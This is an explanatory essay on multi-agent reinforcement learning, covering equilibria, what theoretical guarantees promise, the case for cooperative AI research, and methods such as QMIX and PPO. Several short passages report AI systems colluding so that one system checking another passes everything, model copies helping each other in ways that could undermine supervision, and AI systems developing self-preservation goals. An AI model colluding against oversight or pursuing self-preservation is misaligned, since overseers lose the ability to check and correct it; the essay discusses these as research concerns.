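# Cooperation Among Learning Machines and the Case for Theory in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning

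## Learning agents, equilibria and what a guarantee promises

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Standard applications include warehouse robots, automated traders, self-driving cars and game-playing systems, such as the one that reached grandmaster level at StarCraft II. The field grew quickly from the mid-2010s, when researchers began using deep neural networks. Its best-known methods became popular because they scored well, and most came without proof that the agents improve, settle into stable behavior or stay safe. Researchers disagree about how much that matters, and the disagreement depends on a few definitions.

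### One agent

Reinforcement learning is easiest to understand with a single agent, a program that changes its behaviour in response to reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. The agent's policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards over time, usually discounted so that a reward t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where γ is a number a little below 1. The goal is a policy with the highest expected return.

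The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) gives the example of a Mars rover returning to base. The direct route, down a steep slope, has an expected return of zero because the rover is equally likely to arrive (+10) or fall off a cliff (−10). On the longer route, the rover loses a point at each of two stops and has a risk of about 0.3 of getting stuck (−3), but the expected return is clearly positive. A discount factor of 0.95 could represent a 5% chance that the battery dies after any move.

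The advantage of an action is how much better it is than the policy's average behaviour in the same state. It is defined as Adv(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the expected return after taking action a in state s, and V is the expected return from s under the current policy. For a rover that tosses a coin between the two routes, the long one has a positive advantage and the slope a negative one. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy's parameters (typically the weights of a neural network) along the average of Adv(s, a) ∇log π(a | s), which makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The formula is valid only for experience that the current policy produced, so the agent has to keep collecting new data as the policy changes.

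### Several agents

The standard model for more than one agent is the Markov game. Zhang, Yang and Başar (2019), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field's theory, define it as a tuple (N, S, {Aⁱ}, P, {Rⁱ}, γ):

- N is the set of agents.
- S is the set of states.
- Aⁱ is the set of actions open to agent i. A joint action a consists of one action from each agent.
- P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that joint action a in state s leads to state s′.
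- Rⁱ(s, a, s′) is the reward that agent i receives for that step.
- γ is the discount factor.

Unlike in the single-agent case, the next state and every agent's reward depend on what all the agents do. Albrecht (2021) points out in *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* that Lloyd Shapley introduced this model in 1953 under the name "stochastic game", although papers often credit it to Michael Littman's 1994 work. Game theorists therefore had decades of results on stochastic games before deep learning arrived.

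The rewards determine what kind of game it is. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, the rewards always add up to zero, so with two players one side's gain is the other's loss. Games in between are mixed-motive, meaning the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The same environment can be any of these. Albrecht and colleagues use a grid world in which agents collect items, some of them too heavy for one agent alone. If every agent gets a point whenever any item is collected, the game is cooperative. If only the agents that collected the item get the point, the game is mixed-motive, because an agent can gain by reaching the light items before its partner.

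### What counts as a solution

"Maximise your expected return" fully specifies the problem for a single agent, because one can in principle check whether a better policy exists than the one given, but it is incomplete when there are several agents. The table below shows the Stag Hunt, a one-step game in which two hunters each choose to hunt a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which one can catch alone. Each cell lists agent 1's reward, then agent 2's.

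| | Agent 2: stag | Agent 2: hare |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: stag | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| Agent 1: hare | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Agent 1's best choice depends on what agent 2 does. If agent 2 goes for the stag, agent 1 gets 4 by joining in and 3 by going for the hare. If agent 2 goes for the hare, agent 1 gets 2 by doing the same and 0 by going for the stag. Telling agent 1 to maximise its own return therefore has no definite answer until agent 2's policy is fixed. *Common Inaccuracies in Multi-Agent RL Research* describes this as an ill-posed problem that many papers overlook, and recommends stating the objective in terms of all the agents' policies together.

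The usual way to do that is the Nash equilibrium. Write π for a joint policy (one policy per agent), π₋ᵢ for the policies of everyone except agent i, and Uᵢ for agent i's expected return. Then π is a Nash equilibrium if

Uᵢ(πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) ≤ Uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i and every alternative policy πᵢ′.

In words, no agent gains by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

A cell of the table is an equilibrium if neither agent could do better by switching its action while the other's stays fixed. At stag and stag, each agent gets 4 and would get 3 by switching to the hare, so the cell is an equilibrium. At hare and hare, each agent gets 2 and would get 0 by switching, so that cell is also an equilibrium. Where one agent hunts the stag and the other the hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and could get 2 by switching, so neither of those two cells is an equilibrium. In a third equilibrium,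 which no cell shows, each agent picks the stag with probability 2/3. Both actions then yield 8/3 on average, so neither agent can gain by changing how often it picks each one.

For games with many steps, the procedure is broadly the same. The experimenter freezes every policy but one, trains the remaining agent against them with an ordinary single-agent algorithm, and checks whether its return goes up, repeating this for each agent. If any agent improves, the joint policy was not an equilibrium. A failure to improve is weaker evidence, since training may have missed a better policy.

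An equilibrium can be a poor outcome for every agent. In the Stag Hunt, the equilibrium in which both agents choose hare gives each half the reward of the one in which both choose stag, and learning agents can easily end up there. Early in training, a partner acts more or less at random, and against a random partner stag gives 2 on average and hare gives 2.5. Each agent therefore starts to favour hare, which makes stag even less rewarding for the other. The Prisoner's Dilemma is worse. With the payoffs that Albrecht and colleagues use, its only equilibrium gives each agent −3, when both could have had −1. Agents that share a reward can also reach a poor equilibrium. Suppose two agents both receive 10 if they choose the same one of two actions and nothing otherwise. If each chooses by tossing a coin, they are at a Nash equilibrium, because neither can do better against a coin-tosser, but their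 expected reward is only 5.

Because computers work with finite precision and finite time, theorems often guarantee only an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than a small amount ε by changing its own strategy. Even when ε is small, the agents' rewards can be far below those of a Nash equilibrium. The textbook describes a game whose only Nash equilibrium gives each agent a reward of 100, but which also has an ε-Nash equilibrium, with ε = 1, that gives each agent only 1.

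The other relevant solution concept is the coarse correlated equilibrium. A device draws a joint action from a distribution everyone knows and privately recommends to each agent its part. Before seeing the recommendation, each agent must either agree to follow it or commit to a fixed action of its own. The distribution is a coarse correlated equilibrium if no agent gains by opting out when the others follow their recommendations. Every Nash equilibrium meets this condition, so coarse correlated equilibrium is the weaker concept.

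The game of Chicken is an example of how the device can help. Two cars head for each other, and each driver either stays on course or swerves. If both stay, they get 0 each. If both swerve, they get 6 each. If only one stays, that driver gets 7 and the other gets 2. Suppose the device chooses with equal probability among the three outcomes that avoid a crash. If both drivers follow it, each gets 5 on average. A driver who instead commits in advance to either action, while the other follows the device, gets about 4.67, so both follow. The average of 5 is also slightly more than each would get from the Nash equilibrium in which they randomise independently. Theorists also often aim for the weaker concept because a Nash equilibrium is difficult to compute.

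### What the agents see and how they train

When several agents learn at once, each agent's environment includes the changing behaviour of the others, so its rules appear to change during training. This is called non-stationarity. The probability that agent i's action leads from s to s′ is an average over the other agents' possible actions, weighted by their current policies. When those policies change, the average can change too, even though the transition function P stays the same. Albrecht and colleagues give the example of two programs learning chess, one of which stores its past games and keeps training on an opening that used to win, long after the other has learned to counter it.

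Convergence proofs for single-agent algorithms assume an environment whose rules stay fixed. Zhang and colleagues note that these proofs don't apply directly when the environment is non-stationary. They also note that agents that ignore each other's learning may never converge, but can still do well in practice. Much of the dispute over guarantees comes from these last two facts.

Most agents also see only part of the state. A car has its own cameras but can't count on receiving every other car's footage in real time, and a robot may not know what its partner just did. Each agent's policy then has to rely on that agent's own history of observations, and two agents in the same state may have quite different information about it.

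The common answer to both difficulties is centralised training with decentralised execution. Training usually takes place in a simulator, where all the information is available. A network called the critic estimates returns from every agent's observations and often their actions as well, while each policy uses only the information its own agent will have after training. The critic is then no longer needed, and the agents act on their own. In the lecture slides *What’s happening in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?*, Vinitsky explains that this should help because the world follows fixed rules again once all the actions are among the inputs, but describes the evidence that it does help as mixed. The method also requires somewhere to train the agents centrally, which many applications outside simulators lack.

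Parameter sharing goes further by training one neural network for all the agents. The network stays the same size however many agents there are, and each agent's experience improves every agent's policy. In a small foraging task where two identical agents had to collect one item together, Albrecht and colleagues found that sharing sped up learning, though the versions without it eventually reached about the same return. In theory, agents can still behave differently if each receives its own index number as an extra input. The drawbacks of sharing appear mainly when agents need different roles.

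### Four things a theorem may promise

A guarantee is a proved claim about a learning process or a finished policy, with its assumptions stated. People on both sides of the argument use the word loosely, for at least four largely unrelated promises.

One guarantee is monotonic improvement, which means that no update lowers the expected joint return J in a cooperative game, so J(πₖ₊₁) ≥ J(πₖ) for every update k. Zhong, Kuba and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Heterogeneous-Agent Reinforcement Learning* for a procedure that updates the agents one after another. Their proof assumes that every agent sees the full state and that the procedure computes the advantage of every joint action in every state exactly, which is infeasible in a large game. Monotonic improvement also doesn't guarantee a good final policy, because a team that starts badly and never changes satisfies the inequality.

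Another kind of guarantee is that learning settles at an equilibrium. Zhong and colleagues also prove that, as the number of updates goes to infinity, any joint policy their procedure keeps returning arbitrarily close to is a Nash equilibrium. Some convergence theorems are weaker than they first appear because they prove convergence only for an average over the whole of training. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is to play each action a third of the time. Under a classic learning rule called fictitious play, each agent picks the best reply to the other's record so far, and the frequencies of its actions approach one third each over many rounds. At any given moment, however, its policy is to play one particular action for certain, so an engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy may get a program that always plays rock.

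A guarantee that holds only in the limit could still require a billion years of training. A bound on data specifies how much training is enough. It typically states that after a given number of episodes, the joint policy is within ε of an equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound's usefulness depends on how the number of episodes grows with the number of agents. Three agents with six actions each have 216 joint actions, and five have 7,776, so a bound that scales with joint actions soon becomes useless. Vinitsky lists the search for algorithms that avoid this exponential growth as an active area, and points to one called V-learning.

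The remaining promise is that the system never breaks stated limits. For example, two robots never come within a metre of each other, or a drone never leaves its permitted airspace. Formally, every state the system reaches lies inside a set declared safe, or at least the probability of leaving that set stays below a stated figure. Proving this requires a model of how the robots move and how inaccurate their sensors can be. It may not require any facts about learning, since a separate component, called a shield, can block unsafe actions whatever the policy outputs.

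Guarantees of improvement, convergence and data bounds concern training, and only a proof that the system stays within set limits directly concerns safety in use. In the Mars rover example, the policy with the highest expected return takes the long route, where the rover still gets stuck about three times in ten. An algorithm proven to converge to the best policy would find this one, because expected return is an average and the successful trips offset the failures. If losing the rover is unacceptable, someone has to state that as a limit and prove that the system keeps to it, which may be possible here only if the rover doesn't move.

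## Why cooperation is argued to be a central problem for AI

Two hunters who both settle for hare could each have had twice as much. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020), in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, argue that situations like this are so common, and the stakes sometimes so high, that AI researchers should make cooperation a field of study in its own right. By a problem of cooperation they mean any situation in which agents could improve their joint welfare but can't easily manage it. Four of the eight authors repeated the case in *Nature* in 2021, with two new co-authors. It comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

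1. Agents often have joint gains within reach and often fail to secure them.
2. Machines increasingly act among other machines and among people.
3. Skill at tasks that an agent performs alone does not supply the skill of cooperating.
4. AI researchers should therefore work on cooperation directly instead of waiting for it to arrive with general progress.

### How well the premises hold

Joint gains are impossible only when one agent's gain is always another's loss, which Dafoe and colleagues point out is rare among possible games. If two players have two actions each and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, there are 144 distinct games, and the great majority contain some common interest. A third player usually adds more common interest, since at least two of the three can gain by working together, even if only against the third. This count doesn't show how often each kind of game comes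 up in life. Dafoe and colleagues believe pure conflict is rare there too, but they don't measure it.

Researchers had nevertheless given pure conflict a lot of attention. In a rough keyword count, Dafoe and colleagues found that 10–15% of the citations from machine learning papers to multi-agent work went to studies of pure conflict, compared with 2% of those from economics papers. One reason is convenience. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium policy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the opponent does, so a designer can build a strong chess program without knowing who will play against it. In the Stag Hunt, by contrast, a player who hunts the stag gets nothing if the partner does not hunt it too.

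The premise that machines act among others was partly a forecast in 2020, though few people would dispute it now. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, still called groups of advanced agents relatively rare, but noted that some were already trading million-dollar assets. They expected these groups to become more common because agents that act on their own and adapt have a competitive advantage over systems that wait for a human.

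The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that skill at solitary tasks doesn't carry over to cooperation. In their *Nature* comment, Dafoe and colleagues think cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). Some practical evidence comes from their example of self-driving cars that did well among other autonomous vehicles but struggled with human drivers, who assert themselves in small ways such as inching forward at a junction.

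In theory, better reasoning can also make cooperation harder. Suppose two agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma ten times and both know that there will be ten rounds. In the last round, there is no later cooperation to preserve, so both defect. Both can foresee this, so they have no reason to cooperate in the ninth round either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Agents that can follow this reasoning all the way back, and know that their partner can too, defect from the first move. Agents that look only a few rounds ahead may cooperate for most of the game and end up with higher total payoffs.

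The case for separate work on cooperation is weaker where agents share a goal and strongest for mixed-motive games, where their interests only partly align. Hammond and colleagues expect that coordination failures among agents with a shared goal will tend to shrink as AI systems get better at communicating and at reasoning about each other. They do not expect these improvements to help where interests differ, and they warn that greater general ability may lead to worse outcomes there.

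### Four capabilities

Dafoe and colleagues divide the skill of cooperating into understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. Self-driving cars need all four, and a simple game shows what each contributes.

**Understanding** is the ability to take account of what others will do and why. A car approaching someone who is walking fast while looking at a phone has to judge where the person is heading and whether they know the car is there. Without understanding, agents can miss a gain that none of them opposes. Suppose one researcher is happy to work on either problem C or another problem as long as a colleague joins in, while the colleague prefers C whatever the first researcher does. With the payoffs that Dafoe and colleagues give, the first researcher should choose C only if the colleague is more than about 52% likely to choose it. A researcher who doesn't know the colleague's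 preferences may underestimate that chance and choose the other problem, which leaves both worse off.

**Communication** lets agents share what they know and intend. A car that spots debris on the road can warn the cars behind it. In the Stag Hunt, one hunter can announce "stag", and if the other believes it, both do best by going for the stag. But the other hunter has some reason to doubt the announcement, because with the payoffs in the earlier table, a hunter who secretly plans to take the hare also gains if the partner goes for the stag (3 instead of 2). The problem is worse in Chicken, where each driver wants to be the one who stays on course and may pretend not to have heard the other.

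**Commitment** means making a promise or threat that others have reason to believe. Suppose car A wants to cross several lanes of heavy traffic. Car B would make room, but only if it believed A would keep moving and not stay in B's lane. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, understanding and talk don't change what each player should do. In one version, both players get 1 if they both cooperate and 0 if they both defect, while a lone defector gets 1.5 and a lone cooperator loses 0.5. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does. But if one player can bind itself to cooperate exactly when the other does, the other gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting, so it cooperates.

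**Institutions** are the rules, norms and organisations that shape the game. A car that picks the fastest route for its own passengers ignores the delay it causes everyone else, and software that sets congestion charges could make the car take that delay into account. Another way to change the game is to repeat it. In the same Prisoner's Dilemma, let both agents follow tit-for-tat, which means cooperating at first and then copying the partner's last move. An agent that defects once gains 0.5 immediately. In the next round the partner retaliates, and the agent gets −0.5 instead of 1, a loss of 1.5. With a discount factor γ, that loss is worth 1.5γ when the agent chooses whether to defect. This is at least as large as the 0.5 gain when γ is 1/3 or more, so cooperation can last at those values.

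### What followed

The authors prepared the paper for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, in December 2020. The programme, which the Cooperative AI Foundation keeps online, lists a political scientist and a law professor among the keynote speakers. According to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, a web page from GovAI, the research centre where Dafoe worked, the paper led to the creation of the $15 million foundation to support work on the problems it lists.

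In the foundation's first technical report, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and more than forty co-authors shift the focus from the skills agents need to three kinds of failure in groups of agents.

Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but fail to achieve it. Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, on the American rule of moving right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian rule of moving left. Together the two failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, while copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. The result shows that two drivers can each follow a sensible rule and still block an emergency vehicle, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen on real roads, because the researchers deliberately trained the models to follow conflicting rules.

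Conflict, in the report's broad sense, is any outcome of a mixed-motive game where at least one agent could have done better without making another worse off. It includes wars and lawsuits, but also minor cases, such as an AI assistant that could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, let its user decide later, and cancel the rest.

Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition. The standard example is a market, where pricing algorithms can learn to keep prices high without being told to. Hammond and colleagues also worry about AI safety methods that rely on AI systems not cooperating. For example, one system might check another's work, which does little good if the two can secretly agree to pass everything.

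The main 2026 restatement of the argument, *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues), uses the restaurant example on a larger scale. On a hypothetical Friday evening in San Francisco, booking assistants make phantom reservations, the restaurants' software overbooks in response, and pricing algorithms react to demand that isn't there. Hundreds of people can't get dinner while tables stand empty, even though every program has done its job well.

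Trivedi and colleagues use "solipsistic" to describe building AI as if the world didn't respond to it. Developers train a model on fixed data and score it on fixed tests. Once the system is in use, people, firms and other algorithms adapt to it, so it faces the same non-stationarity after training that agents learning together face during training. Trivedi and colleagues add that the harder a system exploits a pattern in past behaviour, the more reason others have to change that behaviour, so aggressive optimisation tends to undermine itself.

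Developers can try to predict how others will adapt to a system and train it for that. Trivedi and colleagues object that no past data can show how people will react to a system that has never existed, and that people who expect a prediction may act on it and make it false. These problems make prediction harder, but it can still be useful, as traffic planners' imperfect forecasts of how drivers will respond to a new road are.

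Trivedi and colleagues also use the word cooperation differently from Dafoe and colleagues, who mostly mean a set of skills that an agent may have or lack. In the 2026 paper, cooperation is the process by which a whole society reaches good equilibria and avoids bad ones, and Trivedi and colleagues deny that making individual agents more capable can produce it. On that reading, even perfect scores on tests of cooperative skill wouldn't show that a society of agents will cooperate.

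### Would aligned agents cooperate anyway?

Much AI safety research is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals of the people it works for. If that succeeds, separate research on cooperation may seem unnecessary, since people generally don't want their assistants to start fights or buy up everything in the shops.

In reply, Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "vertical" problems, between a person and the machine that serves them, from "horizontal" problems, between two or more people whose preferences all count. Alignment solves the vertical kind. If two people in a Prisoner's Dilemma each have a perfectly aligned agent choose for them, each agent defects because its owner does better that way. Both owners get 0 when they could have had 1 by cooperating, even though neither agent misunderstood or disobeyed its owner. Hammond and colleagues likewise write that alignment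 with different actors can't prevent conflict if those actors' interests diverge.

A defender of the objection could ask developers to train agents to respect third parties as well as their owners, so that an assistant wouldn't book every table in town. If all agents gave everyone's interests the same weight, they would in effect share one reward, and only miscoordination would remain. Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, explain why such consideration may not last. In their example, a hundred fishing boats hear a warning about whales. Ninety turn back, and the ten that carry on return with full holds, so fewer will turn back next time. Considerate agents face the same pressure wherever inconsiderate agents go unpenalised.

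Even agents that all work for one owner may not behave well as a team. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found this across 12 business and software tasks, as reported in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*.

Others expect competition to make AI systems cooperative, because customers will abandon systems that cooperate badly and regulators will reject them. Trivedi and colleagues accept that selection can favour cooperation, but only if partners meet repeatedly and recognise each other, and cheats are penalised before the damage accumulates. AI agents often deal with strangers or through intermediaries, and an owner can retrain a badly behaved agent or relaunch it under another name. But if someone gives agents lasting identities and a public record of their conduct, competition might well favour the cooperative ones. That arrangement would be an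 institution in Dafoe and colleagues' sense, so the objection supports their proposal.

### Would a single controller remove the problem?

One objection is that a single system directing every agent would have no one to cooperate with. A cooperative game in which the agents can communicate freely is formally a single-agent problem, with their joint action treated as one large action. Trivedi and colleagues consider a safety version of this objection, that one well-aligned system offers more tractable guarantees than a crowd of interacting systems that nobody understands.

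The objection often succeeds within one organisation. A firm that owns all the robots in a warehouse, for example, can plan their routes centrally. But central planning has practical limits, and Hammond and colleagues list reasons why a single owner might still use several agents. Parts of a task may have to happen in different places at the same time, the whole task may be too complex for one decision-maker, and a group can survive the loss of a member. Distance can also make central control too slow. A signal between Earth and Mars takes 3 to 23 minutes, so NASA's Perseverance rover has to find its own way around rocks.

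The objection is weaker where the agents belong to different people. Those people would first have to agree on what the controller should aim for, which is the kind of bargaining problem the controller was meant to remove. Bariach and Law refer to Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher who thought people could escape constant strife only by giving up some of their freedom to a sovereign. A central controller, like a sovereign, would be an institution. It is a possible answer to the problem of cooperation, but whether it is a good one remains an open question.

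Trivedi and colleagues think a single AI controller would not be a safer alternative to many cooperating agents. It would still act among people and organisations that respond to it, and no rival system would be there to check a subtle flaw in its aims. They add that open societies expect people to be able to contest important decisions, so even a controller that predicted everyone correctly could lose the acceptance it needs. These points are reasons not to trust such a controller in use, but they don't show that more can be proved about a population of agents than about a single system. The argument for a single controller therefore keeps some force where guarantees are concerned.

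### Can skill at cooperating do harm?

Dafoe and colleagues point out, against their own argument, that better cooperation among agents may harm people outside the group. Cryptocurrencies and seller ratings help criminals trade, and bidders who can coordinate may cheat the seller at an auction. The four capabilities also have hostile uses. An agent that understands its partner knows the partner's weak points, and a device that makes promises believable also makes threats believable.

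They reply with the hypothesis that large and widely shared improvements in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm, and they offer three arguments for it. First, cooperation by definition benefits those who take part, so if nearly everyone gets better at it, the direct gains should often exceed the harm to outsiders. Second, improvements in cooperation add up, whereas improvements in coercion partly cancel out when both sides have them, much as two chess players who train equally hard stay evenly matched. Third, larger cooperative groups seem to have prevailed over the long run, from single cells to animals and from tribes to states.

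The first two arguments assume that these skills are "widely shared". If one company or government gets them well before everyone else, others' gains don't cancel its gains in coercion. The cancelling argument is also weaker for threats of destruction than for threats that only transfer money. Dafoe and colleagues answer that deterrence often works against threats of destruction, and cite the restraint of states with nuclear weapons. But a single failure of deterrence could outweigh many years of success. As for the historical argument, large states often grew by conquest, so their success is poor evidence that cooperation was good for the people they absorbed.

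A more practical reply is to favour skills that are harder to abuse. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that contracts, which bind only those who agree to them, may be safer than devices that let one party commit alone, since such devices can be used to commit to a threat. Cheap talk may also be fairly safe, because an agent that gains nothing from a channel can ignore it.

It would also help to know why agents cooperate. Perrault and Wilder (2026), in *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, discuss incidents in which copies of OpenAI models helped each other during training, often reducing their own chance of success. The copies may have cared about the group for its own sake, or each may have helped because the others shared its goals. Both motives produce the same behaviour until the copies have opposing rewards. Copies that care about the group should then keep helping, while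 copies that were only pursuing a shared goal should stop. The difference matters when one copy supervises another, because rewarding the supervisor for catching mistakes may work if it helps others only when their goals align, but fail if it cares about the group.

### Is reinforcement learning the way to get it?

One can accept that cooperation matters and still doubt that agents should learn it through reward. Dafoe and colleagues, who describe themselves as "especially impressed by and immersed in" the achievements of deep learning and reinforcement learning, call for training environments where cooperative skills are essential to success and researchers can measure them. This is worth trying because cooperation depends on how others respond to what an agent does, and agents that train together get those responses, which a fixed collection of text can't give them.

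Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind, reviewed the *Nature* comment in the Alignment Newsletter and agreed that its goals would make the world better. Shah found multi-agent reinforcement learning "plausible but not obvious" as the way for AI systems to learn to cooperate with each other. Shah suggested that it might be better to train a large language model on text first and then adjust it with human judgments of what counts as cooperative. Such a model would start out knowing a lot about promises, fairness and compromise, while an agent that starts from nothing has to discover them by trial and error.

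Hammond and colleagues review reinforcement learning methods by which agents learn to reward one another for cooperating, or to influence how their partners learn. As of early 2025, they found these methods limited to relatively simple agents and environments, with no real transfer to agents built on language models. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) argues that specially designed rewards can't be the whole solution, because they haven't stopped AI systems from developing goals of self-preservation. It proposes drawing instead on the social sciences, particularly economists' work on how to delegate a task to someone who knows more than you do and wants something different.

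Reinforcement learning is less obviously suited to institutions than to the other capabilities. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, or "changing the game", is harder and more important than playing a given game well. Most multi-agent reinforcement learning trains the players. A few researchers have used it to design rules, such as tax policies, but legislators and engineers can also write rules by hand. A contract or a reputation system can make cooperation worthwhile for agents of any kind. If the rules don't change, learning by reward can even lead agents away from cooperation, as it does for the two beginners in the Stag Hunt who drift towards hunting hare.

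## Why multi-agent reinforcement learning became popular, and the case for judging it by results

Learning by reward has a practical appeal apart from the argument about cooperation. Several machines already share many jobs. Traffic lights at neighbouring junctions hold up the same cars, generators feed the same power network, and warehouse robots share a floor. Multi-agent reinforcement learning gave engineers a way to train machines for such jobs, and a few famous successes and some free software helped it spread.

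### Shared tasks, famous games and cheap experiments

Amazon's sorting warehouses are a typical case. Robots carry each package to a chute for its destination, and if a destination has too few chutes, some of its packages must go round again. In *Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Chute Mapping*, Liu, Iloglu and colleagues (2025), all of Amazon Robotics, treat each destination as an agent that can request up to ten new chutes at each step. The agent loses one point for each of its packages still going round and, to discourage hoarding, two for each chute it requests.

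Ten destinations with eleven options each have about 26 billion joint actions, too many for a single controller to compare one by one. Liu and colleagues instead learn a value for each destination's choice, add the values up, and use standard optimisation software to find the highest total possible with the free chutes. In simulation, their method cut the number of packages going round again by 80% on average.

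Well-documented live uses are rarer. One is a system that sets speed limits on a motorway near Nashville. Researchers are also transferring policies for factory robots from simulation to real machines, as in *Learning Multi-Agent Task Assignment and Navigation in the Factory* (2026).

Much of the field's fame comes from games. DeepMind's AlphaStar beat professional players at StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, a game between teams of five. However, Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that AlphaStar used a central controller to run all its units, rather than a team of separate agents. Projects on this scale used tens of thousands of processor cores and hundreds of graphics cards, far more than most university groups could afford.

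University researchers needed a smaller problem that everyone could share, and Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) supplied one in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC). SMAC leaves out the game's economy and keeps only the battles. A separate agent controls each unit and sees only what is within a fixed distance, while the game's built-in AI controls the enemy. The largest battle has 27 learning agents. One training run took 8 to 16 hours on ordinary graphics cards. The developers also released PyMARL, a free library that implements several algorithms.

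Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, credit PyMARL and its successor EPyMARL with a crucial role in the development of the many new algorithms that followed. They also think these libraries pushed researchers towards the same few tests.

Experiments then became much faster and cheaper to run. With *JaxMARL* (2023), a set of test environments and algorithms that run on graphics processors, researchers completed 1,024 training runs of one algorithm in 198 seconds, while PyMARL took 70 minutes for a single run. *Modelling Opinion Dynamics at Scale with Deep MARL* (Seier, Kaplowitz and colleagues, 2026) trained 1,000 agents in about half an hour on one graphics processor, where earlier work on the subject had used ten agents. Even hobbyists can afford to run teams of language-model agents, since the example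 in Hugging Face's *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026) costs roughly $50 to run.

Kuba, Feng and colleagues (2022) explain in *Heterogeneous-Agent Mirror Learning* that centralised training also let researchers build multi-agent methods by merely extending single-agent code. The single-agent convergence proofs did not carry over to these methods.

### QMIX

QMIX, which Rashid and colleagues first published in 2018, became one of the standard methods for cooperative games. It deals with two difficulties. A team has far too many possible joint actions to list the value of each one, and even a complete list would be little use to an agent that has to choose its own action without knowing what the others will do.

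The method works as follows:

1. Each agent has a network that scores its own possible actions, using only what that agent has observed and done so far. Call the score of the action it takes Qₐ.
2. A mixing network combines the agents' scores into one number, Q_tot, which estimates the whole team's return.
3. The weights in the mixing network are never negative, so raising one agent's score can't lower Q_tot. In symbols, ∂Q_tot/∂Qₐ ≥ 0 for every agent a.
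4. Further networks set those weights from the full state of the game, which is available during training. The same scores can therefore count for more in one situation than in another.
5. Training compares Q_tot with the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next joint action, and adjusts all the networks to shrink the squared difference.
6. After training, the engineers discard the mixing network, and each agent simply takes its own highest-scoring action.

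Rashid and colleagues prove that, under the rule in step 3, if every agent picks its own best-scoring action in step 6, the team's joint action has the highest Q_tot. Ten agents with eleven actions each therefore compare 110 scores instead of 26 billion joint values.

An earlier method, value decomposition networks (VDN), simply adds the scores up. A small game shows what the more flexible mixing gains. Agent 1 first chooses between a sure reward of 7 for the team and a second round with these team rewards:

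| | Agent 2: A | Agent 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1: A | 0 | 1 |
| Agent 1: B | 1 | 8 |

The best plan is for the agents to enter the second round and both play B, for a reward of 8. No sum of one number per agent can reproduce this table. The closest fit puts the bottom-right cell at 6.5, so agents trained with VDN choose the guaranteed 7. Agents trained with QMIX learn the correct value and get the 8.

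QMIX can't represent every set of rewards. If the 0 in the table is changed to a 2, each agent's best action depends on what the other does at the same moment, as in the Stag Hunt, and no function that rises with each agent's score can reproduce the rewards. QMIX still finds the right joint action in this case, but it isn't guaranteed to in others. The theorem guarantees that the agents' separate choices agree with Q_tot, but not that Q_tot is correct. It also doesn't guarantee improvement, convergence, learning speed or safety.

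Researchers adopted QMIX because it outperformed other methods. Across 14 SMAC battles, it had the highest average win rate of the methods that Rashid and colleagues compared in full, and at its best point in training it led in eight of the battles.

Others then relaxed the rule in step 3 so that their variants could represent more games, which in theory should have made them better. *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) retested several of these variants and found that earlier comparisons had used different programming tricks for different methods. When all the methods used the same tricks, the original QMIX beat its variants, and results got worse as the rule got looser. This shows only that the extra flexibility didn't help on those tasks, but many papers had presented that flexibility as the main advance.

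### PPO with several agents

The other method that spread on its results started as a single-agent algorithm. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which OpenAI researchers published in 2017, is a policy gradient method that limits how far the policy moves on each batch of experience. Let r be the new policy's probability of an action divided by the old policy's probability of the same action. For each action in the batch, PPO maximises

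min( r · Adv, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · Adv ),

where Adv is the action's estimated advantage and "clip" replaces r with the nearest value in the permitted range. Suppose ε is 0.2 and the old policy chose an action half the time. If the action has a positive advantage, PPO gains by raising its probability to 0.6, where r reaches 1.2, and gains nothing from going further. If the advantage is negative, the incentive to lower the probability stops at 0.4.

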